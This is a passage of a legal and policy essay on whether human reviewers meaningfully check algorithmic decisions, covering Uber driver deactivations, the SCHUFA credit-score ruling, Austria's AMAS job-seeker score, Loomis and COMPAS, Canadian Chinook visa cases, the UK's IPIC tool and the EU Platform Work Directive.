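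The court may not have shifted the burden of proof to Uber. A court can leave the burden with the drivers and still expect a company to support its denial with details that only the company has. The practical effect is similar, since a company that describes its process only in general terms is likely to lose.

The best reason for expecting Uber to prove that a review was real is that drivers can't find out for themselves. A driver in London can describe the message he received and say that nobody called him, but he can't tell whether an employee in Kraków spent an hour or five seconds on his trip records. Uber can look this up, or could have arranged to record it. The GDPR also supports expecting this of Uber, since it requires a company to be able to demonstrate that it handles personal data lawfully and fairly.

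Drivers also face a circular problem. Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, but the appeal court held that this right covers only solely automated decisions. A driver who must first prove that no human took a real part in the decision needs much of the same information to prove it. In 2021 the drivers failed to prove this, so the court refused them the information.

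Metikoš argues instead that the right to an explanation should also cover decisions in which an algorithm plays a crucial part but a human has the final say. Austria's data protection authority took this broader view in 2020. A driver could then get an explanation without first showing that the human review was a sham. But a driver who claimed that the decision itself was unlawful would still have to deal with the question of proof.

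Uber could fairly object that it is being asked to prove a state of mind. An employee who trusts every flag may open the same records and write the same note as one who considers each flag and agrees with it. If a court can't tell the two apart, a company could lose even though its staff reviewed each flag conscientiously.

The objection is not decisive, because the appeal court asked for evidence of what Uber's reviewers had done, not what they were thinking. Uber could have produced case notes, or figures on how often the team cleared drivers whom the software had flagged. If the team had cleared 300 of 1,000 flagged drivers, it would be hard to argue that the flag alone decided the outcome. A very low number would be more ambiguous, because the software might be accurate, but Uber could then show how the team had checked its accuracy.

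Such evidence will still leave some cases unclear, and one side must bear the risk of a mistake. If the appeal court was wrong about Uber's reviewers, Uber had to explain some decisions it could otherwise have kept private. If the district court was wrong, drivers lost their income through Uber because of an automated decision and couldn't learn why. That difference seems a good reason to put the risk on Uber when drivers ask for information. The reason is weaker when a regulator wants to impose a large fine. The regulator can demand the company's records, and it should have to show that no real review took place rather than rely on the company's failure to prove that one did.

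Requiring the company to prove that a review was real also gives it a reason to produce paperwork. Staff could telephone every driver, fill in a form and still close the account as they had already planned. A court would need to ask whether the calls ever changed the result.

The appeal court's interest in conversations with drivers makes sense if they are treated as evidence of real review. Staff who never ask the driver for an explanation have less opportunity to discover that the software was wrong, particularly when the accusation is fraud and the explanation may be innocent. But an employee can reach an independent conclusion from trip records alone, and another can talk to the driver at length while under orders to uphold the flag. The right to express a point of view is also one of the GDPR's safeguards for permitted solely automated decisions, so it is odd to require it as proof that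 a decision was not automated.

### Two employees and one flag

Uber's rule that two employees must agree to deactivate a driver's account favours the driver, because either employee can keep the account open. The rule helps less if both employees tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose each employee, working alone, would wrongly confirm ten of every hundred flags against innocent drivers. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about only one driver in a hundred. But if one employee investigates and her colleague always adopts her conclusion, Uber will still close ten innocent drivers' accounts, as many as if she had reviewed the flags alone.

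Uber could remedy this by having each employee record a conclusion before seeing the other's. It could then count how often they disagreed and show a court the result. If they never disagreed in a thousand files, either the cases were very easy or the two were not working as separately as Uber thought. The court should also ask what happened after a disagreement. If a manager can keep passing the file to more employees until two of them agree, requiring agreement briefly delays the deactivation but does not protect the driver.

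Two employees who review a case separately can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same records. For example, a driver might give his old phone to his son, who uses it to order rides and cancels several of them. Uber's records might link that phone to both the passenger and the driver, and two careful employees could each conclude that the man was booking rides with himself. If eight of the ten mistakes in the earlier example came from misleading records like these, a second employee working separately would prevent at most the other two. A five-minute call to the driver could prevent more mistakes than having more employees read the same file.

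Agreement between two employees does not show that either was free to disagree, because both may be under the same instruction or target. Nobody has shown that this was true of Uber's staff, but the two-person rule would not reveal it. A court therefore has reason to ask for the team's training materials and performance measures as well as the names of the two employees who made the decision.

### The fine of 2026

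The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has since fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decision-making and for failing to tell drivers enough about the automated decisions. The decision is dated 17 August 2026 and became public on 21 August. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

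The French regulator, CNIL, cooperated on the case. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and in temporary or permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. These categories do not include permanent deactivations for fraud, which were the subject of the contested court cases. The fine is therefore compatible with Uber's claim that a team in Kraków made those decisions, and it is not evidence of how good that team's reviews were.

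Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being", in a statement quoted in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). An employee who looked at every case and approved whatever the computer proposed would satisfy those words. But in draft guidance in March 2025, the authority argued that reviewers must have real power to overrule an algorithm and must use it when warranted. The authority found that no human had reviewed Uber's decisions, so it didn't need to decide how far a reviewer may defer to an algorithm. PPC Land therefore overstates what the fine did when it describes it as turning this guidance into enforcement.

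The word "first" in Verdier's statement may matter more in practice. Uber says that its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute suspensions, and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. A review after the suspension can restore the account, but the driver has lost some income by then. The reviewer's task also changes, because the software has already blocked the driver and he stays without work if she does nothing.

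Uber disputes some of the authority's central facts. It told Reuters, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that it had never automated permanent deactivations and had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, so it doesn't show how many drivers the decision concerns. Uber also called the fine disproportionate. The authority calculated the fine from Uber's worldwide turnover, and it came to about 1.85 percent of the 2025 figure, against a legal maximum of 4 percent. According to AWP's *Uber soll in den Niederlanden 825 Millionen Euro Busse zahlen*, Uber also said the authority had examined policies that the company withdrew years ago. The authority agrees that the violations have stopped.

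Uber has appealed, and on 8 October 2026 the European Data Protection Board reported that there was no final court decision. The question of real review could return in the dispute over low ratings. If Uber produced evidence that employees approved those permanent deactivations, the court could no longer rely on the absence of human involvement. It would have to ask what the employees did before approving them, and whether Uber or the regulator must prove it.

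## SCHUFA and Austria's job-seeker score: how far a human may rely on a score

In the Uber cases, the courts asked whether employees had taken a real part in the decisions. A bank can usually show that someone did, because a loan officer handles each application. But her involvement may count for little if she nearly always follows the credit score. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this problem by examining the score instead of the officer's role.

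SCHUFA, a German company, sells lenders credit scores that predict whether a person will repay a loan, based on the behaviour of other people with similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

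In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, continue or end a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low.

Article 22 applies if there is a decision, if it is based solely on automated processing, and if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include a score. The second condition was easily met, since no human works on the score. The bank's behaviour mattered only for the third, because a score that banks nearly always follow has a significant effect on the applicant. A loan officer's work therefore can't make the score less automated, and is relevant only as evidence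 of how much the bank relied on the score.

The CJEU reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation would let companies avoid Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another make the decision. The applicant would also struggle to get an explanation. SCHUFA wouldn't owe her one because it would have made no decision, and the bank generally couldn't give her one because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

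Under the judgment, a credit score that counts as an automated decision is still lawful if it falls under an exception in Article 22, such as the one for national laws with suitable safeguards. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law met that standard. The safeguards must include a right to human intervention, so the ruling can entitle an applicant to human review of the score itself.

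### Weight and freedom

Under the SCHUFA test, a score counts as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, whether or not the person deciding is independent. Suppose a loan officer is free to lend to anyone and under no pressure to follow the scores, but experience has taught her to trust them, and she refuses everyone with a low one. Her reliance makes the score an automated decision, just as it would if her manager had ordered her to follow it. An applicant therefore doesn't have to prove why the officer followed the score, which is a considerable advantage because habit leaves even less evidence than pressure does.

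The applicant still has to show how much the score counted, and a high rate of agreement between scores and decisions can be misleading. Suppose a bank refuses 96 of 100 applicants with low scores. If 90 of them earn too little to repay the loan and the bank would have refused them anyway, the score changed at most six decisions. If all 100 earn enough, the score probably determined nearly every decision. To tell these situations apart, a court would need to know how the bank treated applicants with similar incomes and better scores, and a single applicant can't see their files.

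### Lenders who looked at other information

German courts have disagreed about what an applicant must prove. The regional court in Leipzig held in May 2024 that an abstract risk that the score would be decisive was enough. Higher regional courts have consistently required proof that the score decided the particular case, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*.

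In *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), the higher regional court in Nuremberg (OLG Nürnberg) told a man that it intended to dismiss his appeal against a credit agency. The agency had reported him to three banks as a "very critical risk" and put his probability of meeting his obligations at under 4 percent. He complained that one lender had refused him an overdraft and another a loan to buy property.

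The agency had sent the property lender only entries from public registers, not a score. It denied sending a score to the other lender, but the court thought it didn't matter whether it had. That lender had also learned of two payment defaults and an entry in the register of debtors, which would normally be enough to refuse credit. The court added that lenders care about income and assets, which the agency knew nothing about, and that they learn more from a person's actual defaults than from a statistical estimate.

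The result seems right on these facts. The general point about income is weaker, because a score can be decisive even when the lender considers other things. If a bank requires both a sufficient income and a sufficient score, an applicant who earns enough but scores badly is rejected because of the score alone. Such an applicant would need to show that he had met the bank's other conditions.

OLG Nürnberg's description of human involvement is more troubling. The court said the person must have the information and competence to answer for the substance of the decision, but also that she need only pick out implausible results and check those. The second statement comes close to the manager's instruction in the hardship-payment example, to uphold refusals unless there is an obvious error. It is also hard to reconcile with the SCHUFA judgment, because if an officer examines only scores that look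 wrong, the score determines the outcome of every other case. The court didn't need this standard to reject the claim, since the man had not shown that a score played a decisive part in either refusal.

A month later, OLG München (2025) told another claimant that he had to identify a specific contract he had lost mainly because of the agency's information, and that general references to credit cards and car finance were not enough. He produced one bank's refusal, but the bank had turned him down because the agency was withholding automated scores during the lawsuit, at his own request. The court also noted that the CJEU had assumed, without testing, that the score was decisive in OQ's case. The claimant withdrew his appeal in September 2025.

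These rulings leave borrowers with a problem of proof like the one the Uber drivers faced, although a credit agency, unlike Uber, may not know how the decision was made. A borrower can turn to the bank instead, since Article 22 also applies to the bank. But the bank can't explain the score, a gap the CJEU had wanted to close.

### When the reviewer can't see why

A loan officer who receives an unexplained score has much the same difficulty as the applicant. The CJEU had considered a similar problem the year before in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about air travel. Under an EU directive, authorities run passengers' booking data through automated checks to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A person must then review each match individually.

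According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the Court acknowledged a "fairly substantial number" of false matches and held that the whole system's suitability essentially depended on this human check working properly. It therefore required governments to give reviewers clear and precise rules, including objective criteria for judging a match. Reviewers must also document their work so the authorities can monitor it.

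Detailed rules need not make reviewers less independent, because they specify what a reviewer must examine and leave the conclusion to her. They may even make it easier for her to disagree with the program's result, because she can point to a criterion that the passenger doesn't meet instead of defending a hunch to her supervisor.

The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention or review. One reason, in a passage of the judgment quoted in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, was that it might be "impossible to understand the reason why a given program arrived at a positive match". A passenger could then lose the right to an effective remedy in court.

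Suppose a program flags a man because he paid cash for a one-way ticket and changed his route twice. If the reviewer knows this, she can find out that he is moving abroad for a job and that a strike forced him to rebook. If she sees only the word "match", she doesn't know what needs explaining. She may clear him because nothing looks wrong to her, or pass his name to the police in case the program detected something she missed, but either way she hasn't checked why the program flagged him.

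A score's opacity matters less when the reviewer has good evidence of her own. A doctor can use medical records to decide whether a patient still needs nursing care, without knowing how nH Predict calculated a stay of 20 days. The reviewer of a passenger match has little evidence besides the match, since she is judging what a stranger might do. A bank is somewhere in between, because it can ask for proof of income but may know little about how the applicant has repaid other lenders. In the Nuremberg case, the agency told lenders about the defaults, which they could assess without a score.

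The ban on self-learning systems comes from the rules on passenger data and doesn't extend to credit scoring, where the law relies more on explanations. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes a February 2025 CJEU ruling about an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check, even though her credit score was good. OLG München reads that ruling as requiring a company to explain the logic behind a score but not to disclose the full calculation. The right to this explanation belongs to the applicant, so an employee at the phone company who wanted to correct the mistake would not have it.

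### Austria's three groups

In 2016 Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began developing a program called AMAS to produce scores for its own advisers to use. The program estimated the probability that a job seeker would be in work for a certain number of days within a set period. It used ten kinds of data, including age group, gender, education, health impairments, caring duties and the local job market.

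AMAS sorted people into three groups. According to PPC Land, the service focused on quickly placing people with high chances and offered those with medium chances intensive support from its full range of services. People with low chances could use 90 to 95 percent of the support measures but not the expensive specialist training.

A mistake could therefore harm a job-seeker. A woman of 51, for example, might have trained as a laboratory technician at a college abroad and then looked after her mother for six years. AMAS had only three levels of education, the highest of which was a secondary-school diploma, so it couldn't take her training into account. If it rated her chances as low, she would lose access to the specialist course that might get her back into a laboratory. An adviser who asked about her training could move her to the middle group.

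Advisers began testing AMAS at the end of 2018, and the service planned to make its use compulsory from January 2021. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited this unless the service found a suitable legal basis by then. The service's internal guidelines gave advisers the final say, but one of the authority's objections was that the guidelines did not bind the service and nobody outside it could enforce them. The authority also argued that shorter appointments would lead advisers to adopt the score routinely.

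The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020. It held that Article 22 covers only decisions made without any human intervention, and that the guidelines were binding within the service and clearly left the decision to advisers. The court thus judged AMAS as the service had designed it. Whether advisers would routinely follow the score was, in its view, a separate question about the service's safeguards that it did not have to answer.

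Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), overturned that ruling two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment. It accepted that the service could use the data to assess people's prospects. But it held that the score would itself be an automated decision if it was decisive in assigning a person to a group. The adviser's final say didn't rule this out, because the bank had the final say in SCHUFA too. Guidelines and training might show that advisers did not rely on AMAS alone, but AMAS could still be decisive.

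This extended the SCHUFA test from a score that one company passed to another to a score that the employment service both produced and used. The service could explain its own program, so one of the CJEU's two reasons largely does not apply. The other still applies, because an organisation can divide a decision between a program and an employee as easily as two companies can divide one between themselves.

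The Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent the case back because the lower court had not established which other factors advisers considered, how much those factors counted, or how the service intended advisers to use the score. These facts mattered because the law governing the employment service did not authorise an automated decision of this kind.

### What persuaded the court in 2025

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the service again, this time after looking at how advisers were supposed to work. It found that their part was substantive and that they were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the score, in PPC Land's translation. The court relied on these features:

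| Feature | How it worked |
|---|---|
| Interview | The adviser spoke to the job seeker before assessing her chances |
| Training | Advisers learned to look for things AMAS left out, such as motivation, debts, housing and detailed qualifications |
| Duty to depart | Advisers had to make their own assessment and correct the score if it was wrong |
| Lasting corrections | AMAS could not overwrite an adviser's change |
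| Monitoring | Offices tracked changes and could step in if an adviser routinely accepted the scores |
| Explanations | Advisers could see why AMAS had chosen a group and ask a designated colleague to check a doubtful result |
| Complaints | Advisers recorded disagreements with job seekers, who could complain to an ombudsman |

These would help the laboratory technician. Her adviser would have a reason to ask about her training, the authority to move her to another group, and no need to worry that the program would move her back.

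The Austrian service was unusual in watching for advisers who disagreed too little, whereas Simon Nash and the patients suing UnitedHealth complained that managers pressured staff who disagreed too often. But specialist training is expensive, so an office short of money might use the same records to question advisers who moved many people out of the lowest group. A court should therefore ask how supervisors used the figures as well as whether they collected them.

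The interview offers weaker protection than it appears to. It took place before the adviser made her assessment, but not necessarily before she saw the score. The service described the score as a starting point for advisers to discuss with the job seeker. An adviser who has already seen a low score may not think to ask about an ambitious course.

The court also relied heavily on the advisers' authority to depart from the score, but that authority doesn't show how much the score counted. The banks in SCHUFA were free to lend to people with low scores, but they almost never did. A duty to depart from the score is stronger than a power to do so, and an interview can bring out facts that the program lacks. Even so, the best evidence of the score's influence would be how often advisers changed someone's group because of those facts.

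### Guidelines without a rollout

The data protection authority cited expert reports of automation bias to argue that advisers might adopt the scores without using their own discretion. The court replied that the service had taken enough preventive and corrective measures, and it saw "no indications" that advisers would treat AMAS as decisive despite the guidelines and controls.

This resembles the Supreme Court's answer to Accardi in 1955, when it refused to let a theory of unconscious pressure outweigh the Board members' testimony. But the Board had already decided Accardi's case, so its members could describe what they had done. The Austrian authority was trying to prevent something that had not yet happened on a national scale, so it had to predict how advisers would behave. Evidence of how people behave with similar programs is a reasonable basis for that prediction, even if it can't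 prove what a particular adviser will do.

The lack of contrary signs also offers limited reassurance, because the compulsory national rollout never took place and the court was largely judging a plan. This was partly excusable, since the higher court had asked how the service intended advisers to use the score. The Amsterdam appeal court could demand more from Uber because its staff had already closed the drivers' accounts.

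But the Austrian advisers had used AMAS in a pilot, and if offices tracked changes during it, the service should have had figures on how often advisers overrode the score. PPC Land's account of the ruling describes the safeguards in detail but includes no such figures. Suppose AMAS put 15 of every 100 people in the wrong group. If advisers changed only two of the 100 ratings, at least 13 mistakes would remain, and it would be hard to believe that the safeguards were working. If they changed 20, the score clearly wouldn't be deciding every case, although some of the changes might be wrong.

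Pilot figures would have had limits too. Use of AMAS was voluntary during the pilot, and advisers who chose to use it may have trusted it more than their colleagues. Those advisers may also have had more time for each person than advisers would have after a national rollout. Still, pilot figures would have been better evidence of what advisers do in practice than guidelines written for them.

The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, but the authority could still file an extraordinary one, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). If the service introduces AMAS nationally, its monitoring should show within months whether advisers are correcting the scores, and the authority could ask to see the results.

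## Loomis and Canadian visa refusals: claims that failed

The Austrian court approved a scoring program after asking how advisers were supposed to use it. Courts in Wisconsin and Canada asked less about the people who received a program's output and looked mainly at whether the reasons those people gave could support the result. They rejected the complaints about software.

### Loomis and the risk score

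Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge ordered a presentence report, which included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten by comparing a person with a similar group. It rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales.

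The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone went to prison or for how long. The prosecutor still told the judge to use them in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history (including his record under supervision) and the risk assessment. He imposed a total of eleven years, six of them in prison.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret, so he couldn't see how the program weighed each factor. He argued that this secrecy denied him a sentence based on accurate information. He also objected that the scores were based on group data and took gender into account.

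The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected these arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It said Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in the COMPAS report, such as his number of arrests, and use other evidence to argue that the scores were wrong. This allows a defendant to correct a false entry, but not to show that the program gives too much weight to an accurate one.

The court did, however, bar judges from using a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. They also may not use it as the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely in the community under supervision. Judges must explain the factors other than the score that "independently support" the sentence.

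Reports that include COMPAS scores must now carry warnings to the judge that the method is secret and that the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals. The warnings must also include that some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk, that nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin's population, and that its designers did not intend it for sentencing.

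The requirement for other factors is useful because the officer in the hardship-payment example would fail it, having no reason for the refusal beyond the program's own. But it is easier to meet in sentencing, because COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history. A defendant with a high score will usually have a record that also seems to justify a severe sentence, so a judge who started with the score could find support for it in the same facts that produced it.

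Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. That distinction is difficult to apply, because a judge who gives a score any weight lets it affect the sentence. Justice Abrahamson, also writing separately, wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She noted that the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers, yet had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief.

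### "Exactly the same"

At a hearing after sentencing, the trial judge said the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. He had used the scores only to corroborate his other findings. The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied heavily on the judge's statement. He had not seen most of the warnings the court now required, but the court excused this because he had given the scores "little or no weight".

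There were reasons to believe the judge. He had named other factors at the original hearing, and Loomis's own lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. But the judge was defending his own decision, and people can't easily know what they would have decided without a score they have already seen. The Board members in Accardi's case also couldn't easily rule out an influence they might not have noticed.

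The statement also didn't fully answer Loomis's complaint. He was worried that the scores might be wrong, so the better comparison is with the sentence he would have received with correct scores rather than no scores. If the program should have given him a three, for example, the report would have called him low risk, and a judge who would have imposed the same sentence with no score might have been more lenient.

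Loomis had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge had relied on an improper factor. He did not claim that anyone had pressured the judge to follow the scores, and the report discouraged the judge from giving them too much weight. Wisconsin's corrections department predicted that its staff would disagree with tools like COMPAS in about 10 percent of cases. The ruling is therefore a poor guide to how a court would rule on a reviewer who had been ordered to agree with the scores.

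### Haghshenas v. Canada

Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian entrepreneur, applied for a permit to start an elevator and escalator business in Canada. An officer at the Canadian embassy in Ankara refused the application in March 2022. In the case notes, the officer criticised Haghshenas's business plan, which forecast a first-year profit of over $540,000 without evidence of any clients. The officer was not satisfied that Haghshenas would leave Canada when his permit ended.

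In *Majid Haghshenas v. The Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023), Haghshenas objected that the immigration department had used a program called Chinook, which he described as artificial intelligence of uncertain reliability. The Federal Court of Canada replied that an officer had made the decision. Justice Brown accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, but he thought the court should ask only whether the decision was reasonable, "whether or not artificial intelligence was used", because any other approach would put process above substance.

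IRCC denies that Chinook is AI. Its *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) describes Chinook as a Microsoft Excel-based tool that shows officers information from the main case system in a more convenient form.

In Canadian law, a decision is reasonable if its reasoning is coherent and the facts and law justify it. The court doesn't weigh the evidence again. Visa applicants also have limited procedural rights, because they have no unqualified right to enter the country and can often apply again.

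The test favored the officer in this case. Haghshenas pointed out that his wife and children would stay in Iran and that he had returned home from earlier trips abroad. Both facts bear directly on whether he would leave Canada. The officer's notes mentioned neither, but the court presumed that the officer had considered them.

### Later Canadian rulings

*AI and accountability* (Karas, 2026) says *Haghshenas* is still the leading authority. The first four rulings in this table come from the survey *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026), and the last two from Mondaq's *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made With AI*.

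| Ruling | Issue with the decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raja (2023) | Chinook could produce notes faster than a traditional review | Claim failed, with no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to miss anything important |
| Safarian (2023) | The notes were mostly standard wording, apparently from Chinook | Court set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical |
| Khosravi (2023) | The reasons didn't respond to a detailed study plan | Court set the refusal aside without finding that Chinook had caused the error |
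| Mehrara (2024) | Chinook had allegedly restricted the officer's discretion | Court set the refusal aside for poor reasons but rejected the complaint about Chinook |
| Espinosa Cotacachi (2024) | The officer refused a whole family quickly and for similar reasons | Claim failed because the applications rested on the same documents |
| Pjetracaj (2025) | Using Chinook allegedly meant the court could no longer presume that the officer had considered everything | Claim failed, with no evidence that the officer had used Chinook |

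None of these rulings departs from *Haghshenas*, but *Safarian* and *Khosravi* show that an officer can't protect a bad decision by saying she made it herself. In *Khosravi*, the judge warned that a refusal may be unreasonable if the software gave the officer a truncated view of the application. *Pjetracaj* seems less favorable to applicants, because it requires "clear evidence" that the use of Chinook made a decision unfair or unreasonable.

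The fullest discussion is in the Federal Court of Canada's *Fatemah Mehrara, Mohammad Amin Rastegar Movahed v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2024). Mehrara, who had trained in chemical engineering, wanted to study management in Canada and then set up a production workshop in Iran. The pandemic had halted her previous business. The officer wrote that she couldn't see how the course fitted Mehrara's career. Justice Battista set the refusal aside because Mehrara's study plan had explained the connection and the officer had not said why she rejected that explanation.

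He also criticised the officer's reasoning about Mehrara's family. The officer had said that her ties to Iran would be weaker because her son was travelling with her, but had not explained why her husband staying behind gave her too little reason to return. In *Haghshenas*, the officer had written nothing about the family in Iran, and the court upheld the refusal. A court that examines only the reasons can end up treating an officer who gives no explanation more leniently than one who gives a poor explanation. Battista tried to prevent this by saying that failing to analyse important evidence can itself show that an officer did not consider it.

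Mehrara also argued that Chinook fettered the officer's discretion, or stopped her from deciding freely. Her evidence was that the officer had not produced the user manuals, that the officer's sworn statement resembled a colleague's, and that, by Mehrara's calculation, the officer had little time to review the file. Battista called the argument speculative. The calculation rested on untested assumptions, and the government disputed it. The judge in the Cigna case took review times more seriously, but he did not require proof of them at that stage.

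The officer's temporary notes in Chinook might have helped, but the department deletes everything the program generates each day. Battista held that the notes weren't relevant, because an officer's passing thoughts matter little, if at all, when a court assesses her final reasons. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* summarises his answer on how much applicants are entitled to know about the software's role: "not much at all".

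However, he said that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice" and that the missing records might matter in a case with risk indicators. These are warnings, based on patterns in earlier applications, that Chinook can show officers. Mehrara's file had none.

### Checking reasons instead of motives

There is a good case for the Canadian approach. The applicant and the court can both read the officer's reasons, whereas an inquiry into the officer's motives would depend on evidence that only the officer and the department hold. The approach also gave Mehrara a remedy without requiring her to find out whether the officer had misread the study plan, seen only part of it or copied a standard paragraph.

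A hopeless business plan is also still hopeless when an officer reads it in a spreadsheet. If a court cancelled the refusal because of the spreadsheet, the plan would only go to another officer, who could refuse it on the same grounds.

But a reviewer can decide to follow an instruction first and write adequate reasons afterwards. Chinook may make this easier, because it offers officers ready-made reasons for refusal that they can adapt. In Bista v. Canada (2026), the government's lawyers could not replace the visa officer's reasons with their own, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Federal Court remits case*. That rule doesn't stop an officer from writing plausible reasons for a conclusion that someone else chose.

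Suppose an officer has 100 applications. Any reasonable officer would accept 30 of them and refuse another 30, and the other 40 could go either way. Deciding freely, she would accept 20 of the 40. If her manager tells her to refuse whenever she can, she refuses all 40 and gives a sensible reason each time. A court that reviews only for reasonableness would protect the 30 applicants whom any reasonable officer would accept, but it would uphold all 40 of these refusals, so 20 people would lose permits that an independent officer would have given them.

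Figures could reveal what her stated reasons don't, since her acceptance rate would fall from 50 to 30 percent. Release rates provided this kind of evidence in the New York detention case, but neither Loomis nor the Canadian applicants had comparable figures. Nor could they point to any instruction to follow a program. The department says Chinook doesn't recommend decisions, so an officer using it may have had nothing to defer to. A refusal that followed a risk indicator would be a better test.

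The way the claimants argued their cases also mattered. Loomis complained about accuracy, group data and gender, and Haghshenas about fairness and reliability. Mehrara argued that the officer hadn't been free to decide, but her main complaint was that the reasons didn't fit the evidence, so Battista treated the software's records as irrelevant. An applicant who wants such records should make the officer's lack of freedom central to the claim from the start, though the department may still have deleted them.

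### The UK's immigration tool

The UK Home Office uses a program called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which makes recommendations. The campaign group Privacy International obtained training materials for the program after a year of freedom of information requests. They refer to recommendations on deportation, bail conditions and the scheme for EU citizens already living in the UK.

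According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, the disclosed documents show that officials must give an explanation if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept it. Officials also have longer to change a rejected recommendation than an accepted one. The group fears that officials with heavy caseloads will accept recommendations simply because it is less work.

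The fear is reasonable. If an official has eight minutes for each case and explaining a disagreement with the program adds four, she must make up the time on other cases to meet her daily target. The time limits also favour agreement, because an official has longer to switch to the program's recommendation than to abandon it. ICE's altered tool in New York created a similar imbalance in favour of detention.

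Still, an official who must explain rejecting a recommendation remains free to reject it. The Home Office could argue that it needs these explanations to find the program's mistakes, and that requiring one in every case would waste time. This argument would be more convincing if the Home Office also checked a sample of accepted recommendations, since officials don't explain the mistaken ones they accept.

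The Home Office responded to the requests for more detail by saying that migrants could use it to "game" the system by submitting false information. Privacy International answered that knowing what kinds of recommendation the program makes would not tell anyone how to influence them. Ruling on one information request, the ICO, the UK's information regulator, allowed the Home Office to keep the remaining redactions under an exemption that protects immigration controls.

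Computer Weekly reported that in August 2025 the group filed a complaint with the same regulator, arguing that the program breaches privacy law. The complaint, *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025), includes redacted copies of the manuals for caseworkers and managers as attachments.

No court appears to have ruled on IPIC. Someone challenging a decision made with it could use the manuals as evidence of pressure on officials, evidence the Canadian applicants lacked. But a court that looked only at the reasons for the final decision might consider the manuals irrelevant. The official may have given the migrant adequate reasons without having to say why she agreed with the program.

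## How newer laws describe an adequate reviewer

The patients suing Cigna and UnitedHealth rely largely on promises in their insurance documents, and the complaint about the Home Office's program relies on general privacy law. Lawmakers have since begun to specify what a human reviewer must be able to do. Most of the new laws are clearer about reviewers who lack authority than about reviewers who have it but whose managers have told them how to use it.

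### Power and protection

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers companies such as Uber that organise work through apps. It protects reviewers from pressure more than any of the other new laws. People who oversee automated decisions must have the competence, training and authority they need, "including for overriding automated decisions". The company may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing this job. Under this rule, a manager would find it hard to defend calling in every employee who made more than five overrides a month.

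It is less clear whether withholding a reward counts as adverse treatment. If a company pays a bonus for a high agreement rate, an employee who often disagrees with the program could call the loss of the bonus adverse treatment, and the company could reply that she hadn't earned it.

It is also unclear whom the directive protects. The protection covers people who oversee and evaluate how automated decisions affect workers. Companies must carry out this evaluation at least every two years. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account, but the directive doesn't repeat the protection for that person. Workers can also ask for a review and must get a reasoned written reply within two weeks, but the directive doesn't require a different person to conduct the review.

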